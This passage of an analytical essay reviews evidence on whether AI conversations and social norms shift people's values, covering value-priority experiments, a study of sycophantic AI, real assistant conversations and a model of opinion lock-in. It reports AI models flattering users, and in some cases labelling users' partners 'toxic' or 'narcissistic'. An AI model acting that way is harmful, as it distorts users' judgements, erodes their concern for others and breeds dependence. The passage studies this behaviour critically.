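Compared with the readers, all three conversation groups shifted by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations towards what Schwartz calls personal focus. They gave relatively more importance to values such as achievement and power and less to values that concern other people, such as benevolence and universalism. The shift had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

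Universalism would take about twenty years to move by 0.4 standard deviations at the rate researchers measured among Dutch adults. Ten minutes of conversation shifted people's answers by a similar amount, and one further task reversed the shift. The obvious interpretation is that the conversation brought some of people's existing values to mind without changing how much they cared about them in general. Rahman and colleagues likewise distinguish between the priorities that are active during a judgement and a person's lasting hierarchy of values.

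It also isn't certain that the AI caused the effect. The conversation groups discussed the dilemma actively, while the comparison group only read about it. Ten minutes spent talking with a friend or writing about the dilemma might have had the same effect. The experiment shows that talking with an AI has a different effect from reading an AI's text, but a group with human partners would be needed to test whether it also differs from other conversations.

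Even a temporary shift in values can mislead a designer who measures it. Suppose that a town's average weight on equality is 0.46, individual weights have a standard deviation of 0.20, and a chatbot interviews the residents about their values. If the interviews lowered the average by 0.4 standard deviations, the measured average would be 0.38. Norm B is better aligned at the true average of 0.46, but norm A would score higher at 0.38, by 0.23 to 0.15. The average would return to 0.46 by the next morning, after the town had chosen the wrong norm.

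### Flattery and real conversations

Commercial chatbots can also influence people by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which 1,604 people got advice from an AI about conflicts with others. Those whose AI flattered them were less willing to repair the conflict than those whose AI didn't. The flattered group also trusted the AI more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again.

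These are intentions and opinions about the AI, and someone can refuse to apologise without caring any less about friendship. But the experiments suggest how flattery works: the flattering answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, so users may have thought more about their own side. Rahman and colleagues' participants also moved towards self-interest and away from concern for others, although nobody had told their AI to flatter them. Two studies with such different measures don't establish a common cause, but they suggest that researchers should look for a drift towards self-interest.

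In a study of real conversations with Claude by Sharma and colleagues, the worrying ones were mostly about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Where value judgements were at issue, users asked for moral verdicts with questions like "am I wrong?". The assistant called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users rarely disagreed.

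Such conversations made up a larger share of user-rated conversations in late 2025 than in late 2024. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

The study did not detect any actual distortion of value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because the user had to notice the distortion and say so in the same conversation. The study also had no comparison group, and a person who asks an AI to condemn their partner may already have made up their mind.

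Sharma and colleagues illustrate the possible scale with a chatbot that has a hundred million conversations a day. At the rates they found, between 10,000 and 100,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort value judgements.

### Models that learn from the people they influence

An influence too weak to matter in one conversation could grow if AI systems learn from the people they have influenced and pass the result on. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model this loop. A group of $N$ consists of one AI and $N-1$ people, who all want to know the same quantity. Each person keeps measuring it, with random errors. The AI collects everyone's opinions and gives each a weight of $\lambda_1$. People then hear the AI's opinion, give it a weight of $\lambda_2$, and treat it as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own opinions coming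 back to them. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group fails to converge on the truth if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the left side is $100\times0.2\times0.2=4$. Each time opinions pass from the people to the AI and back, the influence of old opinions is multiplied by four, while new measurements add only a constant amount of evidence at each step. People's early errors soon outweigh everything they learn later, and everybody becomes more and more confident. With both weights at 0.05, the left side is 0.25, so the influence of old opinions shrinks with each round trip and the group finds the right answer.

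Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each opinion less as a group grows, so the condition may not be met even with millions of users. Their model leaves out fact-checking and everything an AI learns from sources other than its users. It also concerns a quantity that has a true value. If there is no correct weight for equality, the group can't converge on a false one, but it could still become very sure of a weight it reached by accident.

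The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, which repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the copies' own opinions. On all four topics, the copies ended up with similar opinions near one extreme. The researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, so the simulation shows how a loop could work but doesn't show how people respond to one.

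Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts were in users' messages in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They looked for sudden bends in the trend when the service switched to a newer model version, because most other influences change gradually. By their main measure, the trend in diversity bent downwards at all three switches.

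Other results were less clear. Over the whole period, the concepts became less varied in messages to GPT-4 but more varied in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the heaviest users, all six estimates of the effect of new versions were negative, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. People may have used the new versions for different tasks. The range of topics in someone's messages also doesn't measure their values, since a person can stop asking a chatbot about religion and remain religious.

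### The missing link

A norm or an AI system invalidates a fixed value system only if it causes a lasting change in how people weigh or understand their values. There is stronger evidence that such changes occur than that they last.

| Link | What researchers measured | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A norm changes how people act, sometimes against its purpose | Behaviour, by Gneezy and Rustichini | Shown, but it depends on how the norm is introduced |
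| A legal ruling changes what people think others approve of | Perceived norms, by Tankard and Paluck | Shown |
| A law changes people's own views | Attitudes | Mixed, with a null result and effects in both directions |
| A conversation with an AI changes people's views for months | Attitudes, by Hackenburg and colleagues | Shown, but most of the effect fades |
| A conversation with an AI changes people's priorities | Values, by Rahman and colleagues | Shown for minutes |
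| Changed priorities last, or add up over many conversations | Nothing directly | Inferred |
| AI systems learn the changed values and reinforce them | Concepts in messages, by Qiu and colleagues | Modelled, with indirect support |

None of these studies measured grounding drift, so none would have detected it if living with an AI system changed what people mean by privacy.

Some evidence suggests that changes in values can last longer. Rahman and colleagues mention an earlier 30-minute intervention, without AI, whose effects on people's values were still detectable four weeks later. But that intervention was designed to change values, unlike a tax or an ordinary chatbot. Adults' values in the long panels, which predate chatbots, also stayed fairly stable while laws and technology changed.

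The studies of AI were also too small to detect a lasting shift in values, the kind of effect that would matter most. If shifts in values faded as much as the shifts in attitudes did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, a shift of 0.4 standard deviations would shrink to about 0.06. A study would need more than 4,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that, and Rahman and colleagues had 50. A tiny lasting shift could still be important if it accumulated. Suppose a conversation lowers someone's weight on equality by 0.08 and one hundredth of that change is permanent. After a hundred similar conversations, the weight would be permanently 0.08 lower if the effects add up. They might instead level off or cancel out, and no experiment has tested which.

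To close the gap, researchers could randomly assign people to use either one of several AI assistants or ordinary web search for a year. They would ask everyone about trade-offs and concrete cases, as in the panel study outlined earlier. They would need to ask these questions several days after people last used the assistant, and again some months after the experiment ended. Detecting a difference of 0.05 in the average weight on equality would take about 250 people per group at the end, so the study would have to start with far more to allow for dropouts.

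A similar study of norms is harder to run, since few governments would assign taxes at random. But a country that introduces a rule in stages could choose at random which towns adopt it first. Researchers could then compare residents' values in early and late towns until the last town adopted the rule. They should also record how each town introduced it, given what happened in Haifa and in the 15 American states.

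### What a score can assume

For a council comparing two taxes over the next few years, it is a reasonable working assumption that residents' values don't depend on the tax, because no study described here shows that a norm has a lasting effect on value weights. But that evidence is missing mostly because the effect has not been measured, so its absence doesn't justify treating a zero in the formula as a measured value.

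The assumption that values stay fixed is weaker for an assistant that talks to the same person every day. Such an assistant can change a person's attitudes for months and their priorities for minutes. It also talks to people far more often than any experiment has tested, and its developers may train it on users' reactions to it. A score that treats the user's latest answers as their values could also be measuring the effect of the last conversation. The designer can avoid some of this by asking about values through another channel, when the person hasn't just used the assistant.

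For a tax, the risk again depends on how close the town's weight is to the one at which the ranking flips. At a weight of 0.44, a rise of about 0.015 is enough to flip the ranking, and nobody can yet rule out that ten years under a tax would cause a rise that large.
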